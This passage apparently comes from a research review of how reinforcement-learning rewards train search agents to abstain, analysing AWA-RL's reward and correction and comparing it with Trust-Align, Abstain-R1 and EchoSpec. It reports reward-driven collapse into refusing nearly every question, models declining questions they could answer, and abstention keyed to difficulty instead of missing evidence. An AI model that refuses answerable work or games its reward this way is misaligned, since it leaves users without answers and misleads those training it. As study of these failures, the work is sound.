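|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

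An agent whose chance of being right is p gains by answering when p > 1 − p^γ. With γ = 1, the break-even point is p = 0.5. With γ = 0.2, it is about 0.25, because 0.25^0.2 is about 0.76. Penalties of c = 1 and c = 1/3 for a wrong answer give the same break-even points.

The paper instead gives p^γ as the expected reward for answering and compares it with 1 − p^γ, the reward for abstaining. But the agent earns 1 with probability p, so the expected reward for answering is p, and p^γ is a scaled-up confidence. By the paper's comparison, answering at γ = 0.2 would be the better choice whenever p exceeded 0.03. Since no p is below 0.05, the base reward would never favour abstaining.

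A more serious problem is that p is the same for every run on a question. Suppose the agent usually gets the Shirley Temple question right, with p = 0.8. If a search then fails to return her page, the reward for abstaining at γ = 0.2 is still only 0.04, so any guess with a better than 4% chance of being right has a higher expected reward. This trains the agent to abstain on questions that are usually too hard for it, rather than in runs where the evidence is missing.

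### The correction for excess refusals

AWA-RL also adjusts r as training goes on. The target refusal rate μ is the average of 1 − p^γ over the batch of questions, with a minimum of 5%. If m is the share of attempts that were refusals, the adjusted reward is

- r − (1 + r)(m − μ)/(1 − μ) when m is above the target, and
- r + (1 − r)(μ − m)/μ when m is below it.

For a question with p = 0.5 and γ = 0.2, the base reward is 0.13. If the target refusal rate is 20% and the agent refuses 40% of the time, the reward falls to −0.15, which is lower than the reward for a wrong answer. If it refuses 10% of the time, the reward rises to 0.56. Zhang and colleagues smooth the excess refusal rate over successive steps and round it, so that chance variation between batches doesn't keep changing the reward.

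The break-even points above do not include this correction, which can change them substantially. With the correction, γ also sets a target for how often the agent refuses. In training, refusal rates settled within 20 to 30 steps. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the method is stable, but the correction was designed to make refusal rates settle.

### Results on a 7-billion-parameter model

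Zhang and colleagues trained a search agent from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the main version, the "cold start", the agent first learnt to imitate 5,000 successful searches by GPT-OSS 120B, then trained with GRPO on 5,000 questions, with 16 attempts per question. The advantage included both the outcome and a judging model's scores for whether the agent cited all the evidence it needed and nothing irrelevant.

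The tests used three sets of questions that need several facts: HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. At γ = 0.2, precision rose from 0.559 to 0.662 and accuracy fell from 0.552 to 0.529, while refusals rose from 1.2% to 19.2%. The table compares AWA-RL with fixed rewards for abstaining. Wrong answers are what remains after correct answers and refusals. The last two columns apply the earlier scoring rule, in which a wrong answer loses c points.

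| Abstention reward | Correct | Refused | Wrong | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 0.12 | −0.76 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 0.25 | −0.31 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 21.0% | 0.27 | −0.15 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% | 0.22 | −0.33 |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% | 0.28 | −0.11 |
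| Fixed, 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Fixed, 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 13.3% | 0.29 | 0.03 |

The abstentions at γ = 0.2 were far from random. Refusals rose by 18 points, of which about 16 came from wrong answers and 2 from correct ones. Random refusals would have removed about 10 points of correct answers. The agent at γ = 0.2 also gave 4 points more correct answers than the agent with a fixed reward of 0.2, with almost the same rate of wrong answers.

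That advantage disappears when errors are penalized more heavily. At c = 1 the best versions of the two methods score the same, and at c = 3 only the two highest fixed rewards do better than an agent that always abstains. Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2 because it gives the highest RA-F1, their F-score, which rose from 0.556 to 0.585. But in this case guessing raises RA-F1 whenever the chance of being right is above about 0.29, so the score favors a setting with a similarly low threshold for answering. A developer who cares more about avoiding wrong answers should choose a higher γ or a fixed reward.

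The results behind these averages also differed widely between the question sets. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 50.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA but rose slightly on the other two sets. MuSiQue was the hardest set, yet the agent abstained on only 23% of the questions it didn't get right there, compared with 69% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so it hadn't simply learnt to recognise difficulty. On MuSiQue, 47% of its responses were still wrong.

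Small differences between these scores are weak evidence that one training method is better than another. Two runs trained from scratch, with no reward for abstaining and no unanswerable questions, scored 47.2% and 49.3%. If their settings were otherwise the same, the gap of about two points came from chance in training, and it is as large as the drop in accuracy under AWA-RL.

### Alternatives that failed, and why

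Zhang and colleagues tried three simpler approaches.

When 10% to 30% of the examples the agent was trained to imitate were refusals, it refused 11% to 13% of the test questions, regardless of the share. The paper counts this as a failure because changing the share did not control the refusal rate. The trade-off was still good. With 10% refusals in the examples, wrong answers fell by about 10 points and correct ones by half a point, much like AWA-RL at γ = 0.125.

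When an agent was trained from scratch with reinforcement learning, making 30% of the training questions unanswerable led it to refuse 52.2% of test questions and cut its accuracy from 47.2% to 30.5%. After a cold start, the same share led to 1.8% refusals. The paper interprets this low rate as stubborn overconfidence, but all the test questions have answers, so an agent that had learnt to refuse only unanswerable questions would also refuse very few of them.

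**A fixed reward** for abstaining gave the trade-off in the table when the model was trained after a cold start. Without the cold start, a reward of just 0.05 led the model to refuse 99.9% of questions and get none right.

It seems odd that a reward of 0.05 can beat a possible reward of 1. A proof in *EchoSpec* suggests why. Take a group of G attempts with no right answer, of which k are abstentions and the rest are wrong. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are

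- abstention: +√((G − k)/k)
- wrong answer: −√(k/(G − k))

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which cancels out the size of the abstention reward. If one of 16 attempts abstains and the rest are wrong, the abstention gets an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26, whether the reward for abstaining is 0.05 or 0.9. A model that hasn't learnt to search produces many groups like this, so abstention spreads before the model learns to get the reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proof penalises wrong answers instead of rewarding abstentions, but only the difference between the two rewards matters. In a test with a penalty of 0.1, ordinary GRPO pushed abstention on answerable questions to between 61% and 79% within 50 steps. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation restored control over the abstention rate.

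AWA-RL also uses ordinary GRPO, so in groups with no right answer, only the sign of r matters. The correction can make r negative when refusals far exceed the target, and this may do more to prevent the collapse than the estimate of p does. A run without the correction would have settled this, but Zhang and colleagues don't report one.

Liu and colleagues ran into the same problem. They gave 0.5 for "I don't know", but only if no attempt in the group was right. Their 3-billion-parameter model still learnt to default to it on hard questions, which held back its accuracy. Their remedy is mostly a matter of timing:

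1. Early in training there is no reward for abstaining, unless abstentions fall below 5%.
2. Once accuracy on a validation set stops improving, the reward comes in.
3. Even then, a question gets no abstention reward if at least half of the attempts give different answers, since the model is still exploring.

The 0.5 applies only to groups without a right answer, so 0.05 would have the same effect, except in groups that also contain a badly formatted attempt.

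They report an average gain of 15.8 points in "reliability" with a 7-billion-parameter model, with no loss of average accuracy. Their formula for reliability simplifies to accuracy × (1 + abstention rate). By this measure, ReSearch scores 53 on the 80 questions above and its base model scores 49, even though ReSearch had almost stopped abstaining. The measure is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model makes things up less.

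### Two other models trained to abstain

Thakur and colleagues tested models from two other projects on their *Minecraft* questions, using single-shot retrieval. Trust-Align was trained on pairs of better and worse responses, with the aim of answering only from retrieved documents and abstaining otherwise. Abstain-R1 was trained by reinforcement learning to reply "I don't know" and state what information is missing. In the table, the two base models' attempt rates with the ordinary prompt are calculated from their accuracy scores.

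| Model | Abstained, unanswerable | Attempted, answerable | Accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | – |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |

Trust-Align more than halved accuracy, because the models declined many questions they could have answered. On the 395 answerable questions Trust-Align 3B declined, its base model scored 43.2%, not much below its overall 49.1%.

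Abstain-R1 did better, although most of its gain over the base model came from its prompt. When both models used the same prompt, training raised the rate of correct abstention by 12 points and lowered the rate of attempted answers by about 3 points. That is a good trade-off for someone who has to use a 3-billion-parameter model.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that this training moves models along the trade-off between abstaining and answering but doesn't improve on it. They define the trade-off by the best results among the 40 other configurations, many of which use much larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, matched Abstain-R1's abstention rate while attempting 78.7% of the answerable questions. They also note that neither method was designed for this test. Trust-Align trains models not to answer from memory, which the test allows, and Abstain-R1 was trained without retrieved documents.

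### Does AWA-RL do more than move along the trade-off?

In its own tests, AWA-RL at γ = 0.2 kept more correct answers than a fixed reward did at the same rate of wrong ones. But those tests compare it only with other ways of training. Software that withholds an agent's least confident answers also reduces wrong answers while losing some correct ones. To show that the training improves on what the agent could already do, Zhang and colleagues would have to compare AWA-RL with the untrained agent when its least confident answers are withheld.

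The larger gap is that every test question had an answer. Refusing such a question can be a weak agent's best available response, but the results don't show whether the agent refuses more often when the evidence is missing. *EchoSpec* tests this by deleting the evidence. The released AWA-RL model, run with its own prompt, abstained on 0.0% of those questions, no better than agents trained without an abstention reward.

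This is consistent with the worry about a reward tied to the question but doesn't confirm it. Across seven ordinary question sets, the same model's precision and RA-F1 were both 35.9, so it hardly ever abstained there either. That seems inconsistent with the 19.2% refusals at γ = 0.2. A version trained with a much lower γ would behave this way, but the smaller number of passages and searches in the outside test could also have changed the model's behaviour.

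*EchoSpec* trains agents with the evidence sometimes deleted. Its main aim is to stop agents from accepting a false claim because many pages repeat it. A supported correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 1 if the evidence has been deleted and 0 if it hasn't, and a wrong answer earns −0.1. The reward therefore depends on the evidence, unlike the reward in AWA-RL.

The results differed between base models. The version built on Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 37.6% of questions with the evidence deleted and 27.8% with it intact, a gap barely wider than that of models without the training. The version built on Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 52.5% and 25.0%, respectively. This is the clearest sign in these studies that an agent learnt to respond to missing evidence, but it comes from a single training run.

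Zhang and colleagues tested only one 7-billion-parameter model and name testing larger ones as the next step. Those tests are needed because the Claude models that ignored tool refusals also answered many questions correctly from memory. An abstention reward might teach such a model to give only the answers it reliably remembers, or it might suppress those answers too.
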